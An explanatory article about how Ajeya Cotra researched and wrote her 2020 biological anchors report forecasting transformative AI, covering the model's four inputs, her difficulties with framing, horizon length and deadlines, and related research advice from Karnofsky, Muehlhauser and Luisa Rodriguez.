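# Ajeya Cotra on how she researched and wrote the biological anchors report

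## What was the biological anchors report, and why did Cotra write it?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called the biological anchors report, is a long draft by Ajeya Cotra that forecasts when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. TAI means AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain, a human lifetime and the evolution of animals as points of comparison, and then asked when somebody could afford that much. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. A few months after posting it, she discussed the work and how hard she had found it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. The transcript, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future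 could be*, includes her account of how the report came about.

### Cotra and Open Philanthropy

Cotra studied electrical engineering and computer science at UC Berkeley. There she co-founded a student group for effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and taught a course on the subject. After an internship at the charity evaluator GiveWell, she took a job in July 2016, just as Open Philanthropy was separating from GiveWell, and was the first researcher hired specifically for the new foundation. At the time of the interview she was a senior research analyst. When she later returned to the show, 80,000 Hours introduced her as a senior adviser who had led the foundation's grantmaking in technical AI safety in 2024.

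Open Philanthropy's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, want to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes. (The foundation was also the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, as the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, said at the start.) Open Philanthropy splits its giving among three "worldviews", which Cotra described as mixtures of philosophical commitments, rules of thumb and beliefs about the facts. Longtermists think most of what matters morally lies in the far future, so they prioritize preventing human extinction and similar catastrophes. People who hold the other two worldviews, both near-termist, distrust that chain of reasoning and look for more familiar ways of helping. They disagree about animals, with one group funding work against factory farming and the other helping the world's poorest people.

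How much money Open Philanthropy should put behind each worldview is partly a philosophical question, but it also depends on facts that nobody has established. Open Philanthropy calls research on such questions "worldview investigations", and this was Cotra's job. She also occasionally looked at what broad strategy the foundation should follow within a single worldview.

### The 10% claim and the budget

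The question about AI went back to a May 2016 blog post by the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky (2016). In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He called that figure moderately robust, and said he was highly confident only that the probability was at least 1%.

Karnofsky's reasons were hard for an outsider to check. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser had studied what was known about AI timelines, but Karnofsky found little to go on in extrapolated trends or expert surveys, whose respondents he thought were mostly answering off the cuff. He put more weight on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were machine-learning researchers, and he described them as close friends who were fairly junior and not a representative sample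 of their field. They had been working with three other researchers on a list of core open problems, meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do and that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. The list did not look especially long, and the group's combined intuitions suggested a probability of 10% or more. Since nobody had documented most of these conversations, Karnofsky did not expect his post to convince many readers, but he was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also arrive at 10% or higher.

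In a companion post of the same year, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced that the foundation would place a larger "bet" on AI risk that year than on its other focus areas, though not necessarily by spending more money on it. He wrote that without the 10% view, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a less important one.

The matter became pressing again in 2018 and early 2019, when Open Philanthropy was planning its growth towards a peak rate of giving and had to decide which worldviews, and which causes within them, would receive most of the new money. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the foundation now wanted to settle the question and defer less to Karnofsky's earlier conversations. The timing of AI seemed the most urgent of the empirical questions that could change the budget.

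The date mattered because it affects which work is useful to fund. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast, Cotra said the foundation's decisions depended on whether there was a convincing case that transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If there was, the foundation could guess which institutions would build the technology, and perhaps what kind of system it would be, and aim its research and advocacy accordingly. If she had found a plausible case only for arrival in 40 to 80 years, the foundation would have leaned towards slower efforts, such as working with high-school students, trying to influence political parties, and education that takes a generation to have an effect. It would have had less reason to talk to the machine-learning researchers of the day and more reason to talk to people whose children might become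 researchers. A distant date would also have weakened the case for spending on longtermist causes at all.

### How the model works

To forecast transformative AI, Cotra needed a measurable definition. She defined it as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster than it did in 2020. At the time, the economy was growing 2–3% a year, a rate at which it doubles every 25 to 30 years. Growing ten times faster, it would double every two or three years. She conceded that the threshold was arbitrary, but she chose it because plans made on a human timescale lose most of their relevance once the world changes that quickly.

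An earlier version of the method dates from the 1980s and 1990s, when the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain and extrapolated hardware prices to predict when a machine of equal power would be cheap. Moravec predicted human-level AI around 2020. Cotra said he was about right on the hardware but had left out the computation needed to find the program that should run on it. The human mind evolved over an immense number of animal lifetimes. In 2015 and 2016, Amodei and another adviser, Paul Christiano, began to ask how much computation that search would take if people carried it out by machine learning. Cotra's report grew out of discussions with them.

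Cotra's model has four inputs, a structure she reached only after a difficult stretch in early 2020. The most important is the 2020 training compute requirement, which is the amount of computation needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Algorithmic progress lowers that amount over time as researchers find ways to get the same result with less computation. Hardware prices determine how much computation a dollar buys in a given year, and willingness to spend is how much the best-funded project would put into one training run.

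In symbols, let C be the 2020 requirement, A the factor by which algorithms have improved by a given year, S the spending in that year and p the price of one unit of computation. A project can afford to train a transformative model once

C / A ≤ S / p, or equivalently C ≤ A × S / p.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose C is 10³³ arithmetic operations and algorithms are a hundred times more efficient by 2040. The model would then need 10³¹ operations. If the richest project in 2040 can buy 10³⁰, that project falls short by a factor of ten.

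Cotra did not know C, however, so she gave it a probability distribution. In the invented case, the 2040 budget is worth 10³² operations at 2020 efficiency, so the probability for 2040 is the share of the distribution at or below 10³². Repeating the calculation for each year gives a rising curve. For the other three inputs, Cotra used single projections instead of full distributions, with best-guess, conservative and aggressive versions. She told Wiblin that it would have been proper to model the uncertainty in those too.

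The six biological anchors are used to estimate C. Most depend in some way on a figure for the brain's computing power from Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith, whose central estimate was 10¹⁵ operations per second. The lifetime anchor, at the low end, supposes that training a machine might take about as much computation as a brain performs while a baby grows into an adult. Thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so that is about 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor, at the high end, assumes that researchers would have to redo the whole of natural selection's search. Cotra started from the first animals with neurons, more than a billion years ago, estimated how many ancestors were alive at any time and how much computation their brains performed, and added it all up.

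Neither the lifetime figure nor the evolution figure is a strict limit. Developers in 2020 could already afford 10²⁴ operations but had not built transformative AI, and machine-learning models learn far more slowly than babies do. Cotra therefore adjusted the lifetime figure upwards and still gave the anchor little weight. Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), calls the evolution analysis very conservative, because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection. But even the evolution figure could be too low. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains in its guide to the report that Cotra reserved 10% of her probability for the possibility that every anchor greatly underestimates the requirement.

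Most of her weight lies between the two ends, on three "neural network" anchors. (The sixth, the genome anchor, takes the information in human DNA as a guide to the size of the model.) For these Cotra assumed a model that performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times the estimate for the brain, since human designs tend to be somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. She then calculated

training computation = F × H × KP^α.

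F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its experience. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and KP^α is the number of data points needed to set them, with K and α taken from earlier machine-learning results. H, the "effective horizon length", is how many seconds of experience make up one data point. A language model such as GPT-3 gets feedback after each word it predicts. AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, has to finish a game first, which is partly why it took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 although it was some 3,000 times smaller. Nobody knew whether a transformative model could learn from feedback every second or would need tasks that take years to complete. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty for these anchors, and their central estimates range from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ operations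 depending on its value.

A distribution this wide can still give a useful forecast. The anchors together span some 20 orders of magnitude, but algorithms were improving, prices were falling and spending was rising, all exponentially. These effects multiply, so Cotra expected the affordable amount of computation to pass through the whole range in decades instead of centuries.

Cotra estimated the year in which training one sufficiently capable model would become affordable, and used it as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. She told Filan that transformative AI could arrive earlier if many specialised systems together transformed the economy first, or later if developers had the computation but lacked suitable data and training environments.

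### The forecast

Asked for her overall forecast in the episode, Cotra gave a 12–15% probability of transformative AI by 2036, a median of 2055 and a 70–80% chance this century. She made this forecast in 2020, and her figures varied slightly. Earlier in the episode she had said that her median ranged between 2050 and 2060 depending on the day, and Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled the original figures as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

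Before she began the research, Cotra's guess for 2036 was higher, "maybe 20%, maybe 25%". The research moved her towards a later date, though she said it also made the prospect feel more real and left her a little more frightened. The estimate she reached agrees with Karnofsky's "at least 10%", as he had predicted a thorough investigation would. The two estimates are not independent, because Amodei had advised on both. Cotra stressed, though, that the project had broadened a great deal and that the conclusions were hers alone.

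Open Philanthropy cared most about the next 10 to 20 years, the early tail of the distribution, but Cotra thought her approach was more trustworthy for the median than for either tail.

### From draft to podcast

- May 2016: Karnofsky published the 10% claim.
- 2018 to early 2019: Open Philanthropy's plans for larger giving reopened the question.
- About May 2019: Cotra began her main stretch of work on the report, by the dates that Cotra gave afterwards.
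- November 2019: she had an internal draft.
- January 2020: she started on a version fit for publication.
- 9 March 2020: this was the deadline she had set herself for writing all of it. The work went on until about July.
- April 2020: David Roodman wrote a review of the draft, which joined the folder of public reviews only later, as *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* (2022) records.
- July 2020: this is the date on the report itself.
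- 18 September 2020: after an internal review, Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, released it for comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers interested in AI risk. She warned that the numbers were still in flux and did not represent the foundation's institutional view, and she asked people not to pass key graphics around on social media.
- January 2021: 80,000 Hours published the episode.

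## What did Cotra say made the work so hard?

### Knowing when to stop

Cotra had planned a fairly simple evaluation of the arguments Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had made about AI timelines. But "complications came up", she told 80,000 Hours, and the work grew into a report that took her more than a year.

About two weeks after the episode came out, Cotra (2021) explained some of the complications in *AMA*, a written question session on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Over several years of conversations, she had formed the impression that many of the advisers shared one simple argument. The argument was that if a model the size of the human brain could be transformative, training it would take a certain amount of computation, which somebody would be able to afford within a couple of decades. Anyone who thought it moderately likely that a brain-sized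 model could be transformative should therefore find transformative AI moderately likely in that time. When she began investigating this in mid-2019, she found that different advisers believed different versions of the argument. Even if a brain-sized model was enough, there were many possible views about how much computation its training would take, and these views became the biological anchors.

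It is harder to tell when a project like this is finished than it is in an academic field. Established fields teach newcomers roughly how big a result and how complete an argument a paper needs. Cotra mentioned that people sometimes call this unit a "publon". Open Philanthropy's research had no such unit, partly because the work was new and partly because of the questions themselves. There was almost always more to investigate than she had assumed at the start. In the question session she added that researchers usually couldn't reach a fully satisfying answer. They could do a great deal of work and end up with something "still hopelessly subjective" and very easy to disagree with.

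Cotra did not regret most of the extra research, so she rejected the remedy of guessing in advance how much time a project deserves and stopping when it runs out. But she also thought that some detours take a lot of time and teach very little, and she had no firm standard for recognising them. The closest she came was describing the temperament the work needs. A researcher has to be "arrogant enough and weird enough" to attempt enormous questions, and finicky enough to make the answers one notch more rigorous than before, but not ten notches, which would take 20 years.

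By early 2021 Cotra thought she had become better at resisting sub-questions and finding short cuts to the main one. The report has at least one such short cut, in its forecast of how far hardware can improve. Cotra noted that computing had improved by 12 orders of magnitude in about 70 years and assumed half as many, six, over the next 80, instead of studying the physical limits of computing. She told Wiblin that this was "not very thoroughly done".

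### Defensive writing

Cotra expected only to clean up her internal draft for publication. But she knew that prominent machine-learning researchers would read the new version, and she found herself adding material to show them that she knew the field. She called this "defensive writing". Everything she added was true, she could explain it well, and much of it rested on mathematics, but it had little to do with her main point. For example, she wrote ten pages of machine-learning theory, which she still considered a reasonable introduction to the subject. She also wanted to spend more time on hardware forecasting, where she could say things that "didn't sound stupid".

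The 2020 training compute requirement mattered far more than anything else in the model, and it was the hardest part to define and defend. Much of the case for it consisted of intuitions that Cotra did not know how to formalise.

This fear went beyond one draft. In the question session, Cotra wrote that she would do her job significantly better if she worried less about experts thinking her dumb, whether for a mistake, a gap in her technical knowledge or a weak reply to an objection. Worrying less would help her judge when a topic deserved more digging, and she would write more freely, without getting stuck on the exact wording of a caveat. On the podcast, she said she had to work hard to curb the instinct, which included a wish to "dilute the crazy speculative stuff with a lot of facts". She did not describe a particular technique for doing so.

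### Effective horizon length

Cotra said the crux while she was writing those ten pages was the effective horizon length, which was "messy and not found in any textbook". Roughly, this is how long a model must act before it gets useful feedback. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an article by the AI forecasters at AI Futures Project, quotes the report's more exact definition. Training a model means making a long series of small changes to it. The effective horizon length is the average amount of data the model must process before one can reliably tell whether such a change made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in "subjective seconds", or seconds of the model's own experience. If a model were learning to run a company, months might pass before anyone could tell whether a change of strategy had helped.

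In Cotra's formula, training computation rises in proportion to the horizon length. If the horizon goes from one second to a million seconds, or about 12 days, and everything else stays the same, training takes a million times as much computation. That factor is as large as all the hardware progress Cotra assumed for the next 80 years, so a better hardware forecast could hardly make up for a bad guess about the horizon.

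Taking horizon length into account at first made Cotra expect transformative AI later. Then several readers of an early draft, including some who expected a fairly long wait, told her that she was giving too little weight to short and medium horizons, and she gave them more. People who expected transformative AI sooner than she did often criticized the concept of horizon length itself. Some thought that it made no sense, others that computation rises more slowly than in proportion to the horizon, and others that models trained on short horizons would transform the economy anyway. One participant in the question session asked her to imagine that transformative AI had arrived in 2025 and to say where her model had gone wrong. The first error she named was horizon length, because feedback after about every token (a word or a piece of one) would have turned out to be enough.

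A similar term, "time horizon", is now common in AI research. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with introducing it. But METR (2026), the research organisation Cotra later joined, defines a system's time horizon as the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. This describes the work a trained system can do, whereas effective horizon length describes how long a system in training must wait for useful feedback.

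### The framing crisis

After starting on the publishable version, Cotra spent most of January and half of February 2020 "really stressed out" about how to frame the model. Until then she had been asking how much computation it takes to train transformative AI, and when that much would be available. She realized that there was no single amount, because the computation needed falls as algorithms improve.

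On the podcast, she gave the example of a requirement of X in 2020 that falls to a tenth of X by 2030. Suppose X is 10³³ operations, so the 2030 requirement is 10³². A forecaster who treats 10³³ as "the amount needed" will wrongly conclude that a project with 10³² operations in 2030 falls short by a factor of ten. Using 10³² instead would make a project with that many operations in 2020 seem able to train the model when it could not. Two people who name different amounts might not disagree, because one could have 2020 in mind and the other 2030.

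Cotra solved this by measuring the requirement at 2020 algorithmic efficiency and treating algorithmic progress as a separate input. In the example, the requirement stays at 10³³. Algorithms improve tenfold by 2030, so 10³² operations in 2030 do the work of 10³³ at 2020 efficiency, which is just enough for the project to build the model. Her four-part structure came out of this period, which she called an "angsty phase".

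Separating the two inputs let Cotra look for evidence on each. She knew of only two sources on algorithmic progress. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered a range of computing tasks, few of them in machine learning. As Cotra remembered the results, the computation needed for a given performance halved every one to two and a half years. OpenAI's blog post *AI and Efficiency* found that it halved about every 13 to 16 months for a standard test of image recognition. Cotra assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI. Researchers can measure their improvement directly on a test that a machine has already passed, but nobody could yet train a transformative model and then work on reducing the computation it needed. In her example, the computation needed falls tenfold in a decade, which means it halves about every three years.

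Cotra also had to tie her comparison with the brain to a date. She pointed out that an estimate of the brain's computing power would be the same in 1960 as in 2050, while machines start out worse than their biological counterparts and eventually overtake them. Her assumption that a transformative model would be ten times larger than the brain estimate therefore applied only to 2020 technology.

During those weeks she had imagined demanding readers telling her that "the amount of computation to train a transformative model" did not exist. Looking back, she was glad this had bothered her and thought it had made the report stronger. At other times, she said, you are "killing yourself" over a point when it would be enough to write, "This is a vague, fuzzy notion, but you know what I mean". She found it very hard to tell the two situations apart. In this case the precision seems to have mattered,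 because leaving out the year could change the answer tenfold for each decade.

Wiblin said that when he cannot rigorously justify an important judgement, he just gives his honest number and does not feel bad when others disagree. Cotra admitted to "a lot of physics envy", but she did not want to abandon justification altogether. She believed the report had made progress in supporting some claims that had previously been bare intuitions, though she had hoped to do the same for many others and had to give up.

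Cotra also raised an objection to fixing the year. Perhaps no realistic amount of computation would produce transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, which would make the question unhelpful. She thought this deserved at most a 50% probability. Her range of estimates was so wide that she distrusted anyone's intuitions about it, including those of AI experts, who have no training in judging what 15 extra orders of magnitude of computation could not do.

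### Responsibility for the number

Cotra's forecast depended heavily on the weights she gave to the lifetime anchor, the evolution anchor and the ones in between, and she called her way of choosing them "alchemy". A forecaster can set out all the considerations well and still weigh them badly. Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast for decisions about its budget, and as long as Cotra thought her job was to get the right number, she found the work "really, really scary and stressful".

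So she tried to see her task as laying out the arguments and building a model in which people could follow how the inputs became outputs. The next person who wanted a view on timelines would not have to repeat all her work, but would still have to put in their own numbers. Cotra said this view of the job was really important for her mental health. Wiblin remarked that she had a decent chance of controlling whether she succeeded at this, but much less control over whether she found the right number.

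Cotra's answers in the question session suggest that the facts and structure of a forecast are the easiest parts for other people to improve. Someone who has researched hardware prices may know more than she does, and she can adopt the better figure. Someone else may work out in detail what she only guessed at, such as how revenue from early AI systems pays for later ones, and persuade her to change the model's structure. But in her experience, most large and lasting disagreements are about how much weight to give each consideration. People rarely change their minds about those weights, even after long conversations, and an argument that convinces one person may not convince another. A clear model helps with facts and structure, and it at least lets people see when they disagree only about the weights.

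When she posted the draft, Cotra told readers that she had concentrated on the framework's structure and had not pinned down many of the inputs. The organisation Ought connected its forecasting platform, Elicit, to the model so that readers could see one another's estimates. By the time of the question session, Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, had released a version that treated a scaled-up GPT-3 as a separate hypothesis. That hypothesis implied a median of 2040 if Cotra's other assumptions stayed the same. One participant, whose median was about 2032, told her that he explained his view by saying, "It's like Ajeya's, except..."

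Cotra still had to give Open Philanthropy a number, but she did not think it should make anyone confident. She told Filan that people should have been very uncertain about timelines before her report and should remain so after it. She hoped to change how they spread that uncertainty across possible dates. One camp she had noticed expected human-level AI any day, and another put it around 70 years away. The report gave reasons to take the years in between seriously.

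### Colleagues and feedback

Cotra enjoyed the beginning of the project most, when her audience was mainly herself and Karnofsky. She read the advisers' arguments, looked for problems and explained what she had learned, so she always had somebody else's reasoning to react to. She found it much less rewarding to face a blank page and explain everything to a reader who had "no idea what you're talking about".

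When Wiblin later asked what she disliked about her job, Cotra talked about how few people she could share the work with. She compared Open Philanthropy with GiveWell, where about ten researchers debate the difficult judgements behind the charity recommendations. GiveWell publishes a spreadsheet with a column for each person and usually reports the median. Open Philanthropy had about 45 staff, spread thinly over very different subjects. Three or four of them had thought about AI timelines to some extent, and perhaps two had studied them deeply. Cotra felt responsible for reaching a bottom-line number "without a lot of feedback", and without the comfort of many people entering their own numbers. She did get some feedback, which changed her mind about horizon lengths. But colleagues in other areas found her work hard to follow, and staff often discovered that hardly anyone except their manager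 and a few decision-makers had read a report they had worked hard on.

In her later interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in 2025, Cotra said she had been lonely for almost all her time at Open Philanthropy. She compared Karnofsky to the head of an academic research group. He gave her a lot of time and was interested in her results, but her research was her own project, not part of something larger he was building. Her research went so deep mainly because he wanted his staff to have replies to the top ten counterarguments, and replies to the replies. Cotra had the same instinct. She would often work on a question for months until she could hold a long conversation with critics who were more worried about AI than she was and with critics who were less worried. She thought that under different leadership, Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do this kind of research.

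Cotra also had little feedback from outside the effective altruism and AI alignment communities. In the question session, she wrote that she had not engaged much with people beyond them, and guessed that very few had heard of the report. Most of the academics whose opinion had worried her probably never saw the draft. She kept the release small partly because some of the people she consulted feared that publicity would encourage others to build more capable AI. She was not convinced that this risk outweighed the benefits, but she respected their judgement.

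### Missed deadlines and GPT-3

Cotra thought missing deadlines was inevitable in this kind of research. A researcher believes she understands the subject, sits down to write, and finds that she doesn't. She then has to push the deadline back, often "many times over". Cotra found this disheartening, though it helped to know it was likely to happen.

The delay also affected how well the report suited its audience. Cotra had preliminary conclusions in early 2020 and spent the following months trying to get everything right. According to the dates in her 2022 update, she finished most of the work about a month after OpenAI released GPT-3, and the internal review lasted until September. If she had met her 9 March deadline and the review had taken as long, the report would have come out shortly before GPT-3.

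Cotra had written much of the report to persuade sceptical academics that AI might well become extraordinarily capable soon. Many academics had been dismissive of GPT-2, she said, but she saw very little of that attitude towards GPT-3. On Twitter she saw people say they had thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away and now thought it was ten. Her evidence was only what she happened to read, so it doesn't establish how many academics changed their minds. But some of the people she had hoped to persuade now felt she was labouring the point, and argued that transformative AI would arrive much sooner than she expected.

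Cotra told Wiblin she wished she had "gotten it out" and had people arguing with her that it could never happen. She was a little "salty" about this but did not consider it a big deal. The experience made her question whether long, careful forecasts were a sustainable way to study such a fast-moving field. In the question session she said that developments in 2022 would probably make facts gathered in 2021 obsolete, which was one reason she put more effort into general reasoning than into collecting facts. She still thought AI was moving slowly enough to leave plenty of room for analysis like hers, at least for a researcher trying to be efficient.

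## How did her experience become advice for other researchers?

Four days after the 80,000 Hours interview came out, a researcher posting as MichaelA quoted long passages of it in an EA Forum thread about the episode and wrote that much of Cotra's account matched his own work. Most of the topics he had started writing about had grown into side documents, which had led to more side documents. He thought the extra work was usually worth doing, and some of the offshoots were more valuable than the original project. But he had missed a lot of deadlines, and he was often unsure when to call something finished.

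By comparison, MichaelA had settled the question and basic design of an academic psychology project in his Honours year before he began, and he finished it on schedule with no tangents. He took this as weak evidence that the sprawl wasn't just his own way of working. This is only one person's experience, but it fits Cotra's point that people in established fields learn how big a piece of work should be.

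The written guides to this kind of research come more from Cotra's colleagues than from the podcast. In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* (2022), Karnofsky collected tips from his own projects and from working with teammates. He credited Cotra with the tips to avoid "flow states" and to write a short version of a difficult point straight away instead of leaving a "to do". Neither tip comes up in the podcast's discussion of big reports, so Karnofsky probably learned them from working with her.

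That same year, Luke Muehlhauser published *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, which gives the biological anchors report as an example of the kind of work he wanted more of. For advice on the research process, he referred readers to four of Karnofsky's essays, including the one with Cotra's two tips.

### Restating the hypothesis

In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky calls a vaguely defined task with no clear goal and no clear sign of when it is finished a "wicked problem". His example, reconstructed from memory, is from 2007, when he and Elie Hassenfeld had just founded GiveWell and were writing up its first recommendations. He started to write that they had found the charity that saves the most lives per dollar, but realized that they hadn't. They were less confident in their top charity than in some they had ranked below it. So he tried writing down exactly what they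 had done. They had emailed 107 organisations, heard back from 59, chosen 12 finalists and been most impressed by one. That was true, but he couldn't see why anybody would want to read it.

The first version was so strong that defending it would have taken far too much work, and the second was too weak to be worth defending. Karnofsky's method is to keep restating the claim until it is both defensible and worth making. In his third attempt, he claimed that GiveWell's top charities had verifiable, demonstrated impact and room for more funding, and that GiveWell ranked them by estimated cost-effectiveness.

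Even this version led him into a long detour. He decided to check that none of the 48 organisations that hadn't replied had good evidence on their websites. He got through six in the first hour and expected the whole list to take about eight hours. Then he came to a water charity that cited academic research, and two weeks later he was only a third of the way down the list. He later thought he could have avoided this sort of detour by rephrasing a sentence.

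Cotra also resolved her framing problem by restating her question. But Karnofsky mostly recommends restating a question to avoid work, while Cotra's new question added work because it required a separate forecast of algorithmic progress.

### Outlines and interruptions

In *Learning By Writing*, Karnofsky describes reading the one to three most prominent pieces on a topic and then arguing for an answer in writing, long before he is qualified to have one. He lists the weaknesses in his case, picks a sub-question that could change the answer, reads about it, and revises the claim or switches sides. He repeats this process many times.

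When he investigated whether life has improved over human history, he first wrote that it had improved steadily. He later tried arguing that hunter-gatherers got some important things right that modern societies still haven't matched. He now thinks both claims are wrong. But writing down the first claim helped him see that his case was weakest on hunter-gatherers, so he would learn more by looking into them than by studying any single chart of the last few centuries.

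In *Useful Vices*, Karnofsky recommends always working from a complete outline, along the lines of "I think I can show A with this kind of evidence and B with that kind, and therefore C". Before doing the research, the writer asks somebody whether the piece would be valuable if every point held up. If a point proves shaky, the writer goes back to the outline before investigating further, because a different argument might not need that point. Karnofsky treats the outline as a guess and expects it to change constantly.

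An outline like this might have helped Cotra catch some of her defensive writing, because ten pages of machine-learning theory would have had to support a particular step in the argument. But she could not have outlined the four-part model at the start, because she found that structure only after finishing an internal draft.

Cotra's tip about flow states has a similar purpose, because an absorbed writer enjoys the work but is less likely to notice that the argument isn't coming out as planned. Karnofsky thinks the best interruption comes from a colleague who knows the topic and has done similar work. He suggests telling that person when an argument looks weak, asking them before starting a deep investigation, and admitting to dread about the next section even when there is no obvious reason for it. At GiveWell, Hassenfeld wanted everything done much less thoroughly than Karnofsky did. Karnofsky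 guesses that he ended up being three times as thorough as Hassenfeld wanted and a third as thorough as he had wanted to be himself.

Cotra had few colleagues who could do this for her. As a partial substitute, Karnofsky suggests imagining an outsider who interrupts to comment on the work. Cotra did imagine outsiders, which led her both to write defensively and to fix her framing. The imaginary outsider probably helps most by asking why a passage matters to the conclusion.

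### Patching a gap

Cotra's other tip, which Karnofsky calls duct tape, applies when a writer reaches a point they haven't thought through. Instead of leaving a "to do", Karnofsky advises writing the shortest version of what they currently believe, without any new research. If it still seems adequate when they reread the piece, they can leave it alone. A "to do" leaves a task of unknown size for later, when the writer may have forgotten what they meant, and makes it harder to estimate how much work remains. Worse, the point may turn out to be indefensible after other sections rely on it.

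This is hard to reconcile with the weeks Cotra spent on her framing, which she was later glad she had spent. A patch in January 2020 would have saved her time but left the flaw in the model.

Rereading might not have exposed the problem, because Cotra had already worked with the undated question, and it seems to have begun to trouble her only when she was writing for strangers. A patch seems safe when little else depends on it, but if the whole model does, somebody other than the writer should probably look at it soon.

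### Pace and deadlines

Karnofsky advises researchers to keep estimating when they will finish if the remaining sections go at the same pace as the completed ones. At that pace, someone who has spent nine weeks on three of fifteen sub-questions will need another 36 weeks for the other twelve. He often sees people investigate the first two or three sub-questions very thoroughly without noticing that it would take years to investigate all of them that way. Updating the estimate gives them a reason to cut the project down.

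Early in a project, Karnofsky treats a deadline mainly as a "deadline to have a better deadline". A researcher might guess that the work will be done by 1 July. When that day comes, they should at least be able to say that they have covered a third of the questions, that the rest would take until September, and that they are narrowing the project because that is too long. In GiveWell's first year, the founders planned to publish recommendations for five causes by Thanksgiving. They worked through the night and cut a great deal, but didn't publish the first until 6 December, and Karnofsky believes the last came out around May. He blames the delay on having no idea how much work there was, and he now advises against heroic sprints to catch up. He aims for a little progress on 95% of days and in every week.

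Cotra's deadline of 9 March could have served this purpose. By then she had settled her framing and knew much more about the remaining work than she had in January. But loose deadlines are also risky for people who tend to keep improving a draft, and she later wished she had released hers sooner.

Luisa Rodriguez, who had written reports on nuclear war and the collapse of civilisation, needed firmer deadlines. She told the philosopher Robert Long on an 80,000 Hours podcast that she had published on the EA Forum only because someone was paying her and they had agreed on a date. When the day came, publishing felt like the wrong thing to do, and she thought she could have kept working for years. During her research on civilisational collapse, she and Long spoke every day for months. She promised to pay him if she missed her goals, and thinks she ended up paying him hundreds of dollars.

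Years later she did the same job for Long, who tended to feel that a project wasn't finished until he had solved the problem. If he tried to postpone a deadline by two weeks, she held him to the original date. Karnofsky's flexible deadlines suit the early months, when nobody knows how large the task is. The fixed dates that worked for Rodriguez and Long seem better for the end, when the writer has a usable draft but doesn't want to stop working on it.

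### How much rigour is enough

When a sub-question looked likely to take over a GiveWell report, Karnofsky would ask whether the researcher wanted to spend another 100 hours on it or write a few sentences giving their best guess. The guess could go in a section called "Questions for further investigation". Sometimes the right choice was to spend the 100 hours.

He also has a test for a whole report, which is to ask how many hours a critic would need to show that the conclusion is significantly off in a particular direction, or much less robust than the writer claims. The answer depends on the critic, so he uses three versions:

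- A-hardness is the minimum time for anyone in the world.
- B-hardness is the minimum for anyone who isn't very hard to reach, including people who know the subject well.
- C-hardness is the time a reasonably smart but not very informed person would need, working alone.

Karnofsky recalls that GiveWell became much more successful with donors once its staff could answer every question satisfactorily for an hour. He estimates that GiveWell's C-hardness was about ten hours at that stage, and guesses that its A-hardness has since passed 100.

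By this test, Cotra's pages of machine-learning theory added almost nothing, because a critic who wanted to change her forecast could skip them and dispute the horizon length. The test also helps with her complaint that answers like hers are so easy to disagree with, because Karnofsky is asking about showing that an answer is wrong, which is harder than disagreeing with it.

The test's weakness is that a forecast about the distant future may survive many hours of criticism simply because there is so little evidence to check it against. Karnofsky notes that a critic of a report that doesn't claim much rigour often has to show that the argument is "basically noise".

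### Whether to give a number

Muehlhauser's first piece of advice is that researchers should be bold, attack the big question directly and try to reach a quantitative answer, even though it will be "unjustified in many ways" and they will have to revise it. Cotra found the work bearable only when she stopped thinking it was her job to find the right number.

In practice the two positions are closer than they sound, since Cotra did publish a forecast and Muehlhauser asks only for a tentative one. They differ on what the researcher should count as success. A funder needs a figure to make decisions, so building a clear model can't be the researcher's whole job. But thinking "my job is to build a clear model" may be what allows an anxious researcher to produce a figure at all.

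Rodriguez took a similar approach to her model of nuclear war. Putting probabilities into it "felt horrible", she told Long, and she felt she ought to know more mathematics. When she was very unsure about an input, she started by treating every possible value as equally likely. Then she asked whether she believed that, and if she didn't, she moved some probability towards the values she found more plausible. For the number of weapons used in a war, she could think of military strategies that would use very few or very many, and fewer reasons to expect something in between, so she drew a curve that was high at both ends.

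Rodriguez took comfort in explaining each choice and linking to the model, so that anyone who thought her reasoning was bad could enter a different number. This is very close to Cotra's view that the next person should put in their own numbers. But Rodriguez had an advantage, as she acknowledged, because many of her inputs were things like the number of existing weapons or published estimates of the smoke from a burning city. Cotra's most important input had no comparable data behind it.

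### Early drafts and long reports

Muehlhauser tells researchers to ask for advice early and to share "scrappy" drafts, especially with people who have already finished this kind of project. In *Learning By Writing*, Karnofsky gets feedback on a draft last, once he can no longer easily find holes in his argument. But he talks to knowledgeable people before that and recommends frequent check-ins with a manager.

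Readers of an early draft changed Cotra's mind about horizon lengths, which gives some support to Muehlhauser. Rodriguez agrees with him more strongly. She said she had often delayed sharing her work so she could improve it first, and warned that a researcher can spend a year on something that would have turned out very different and much better if they had asked anyone about its direction.

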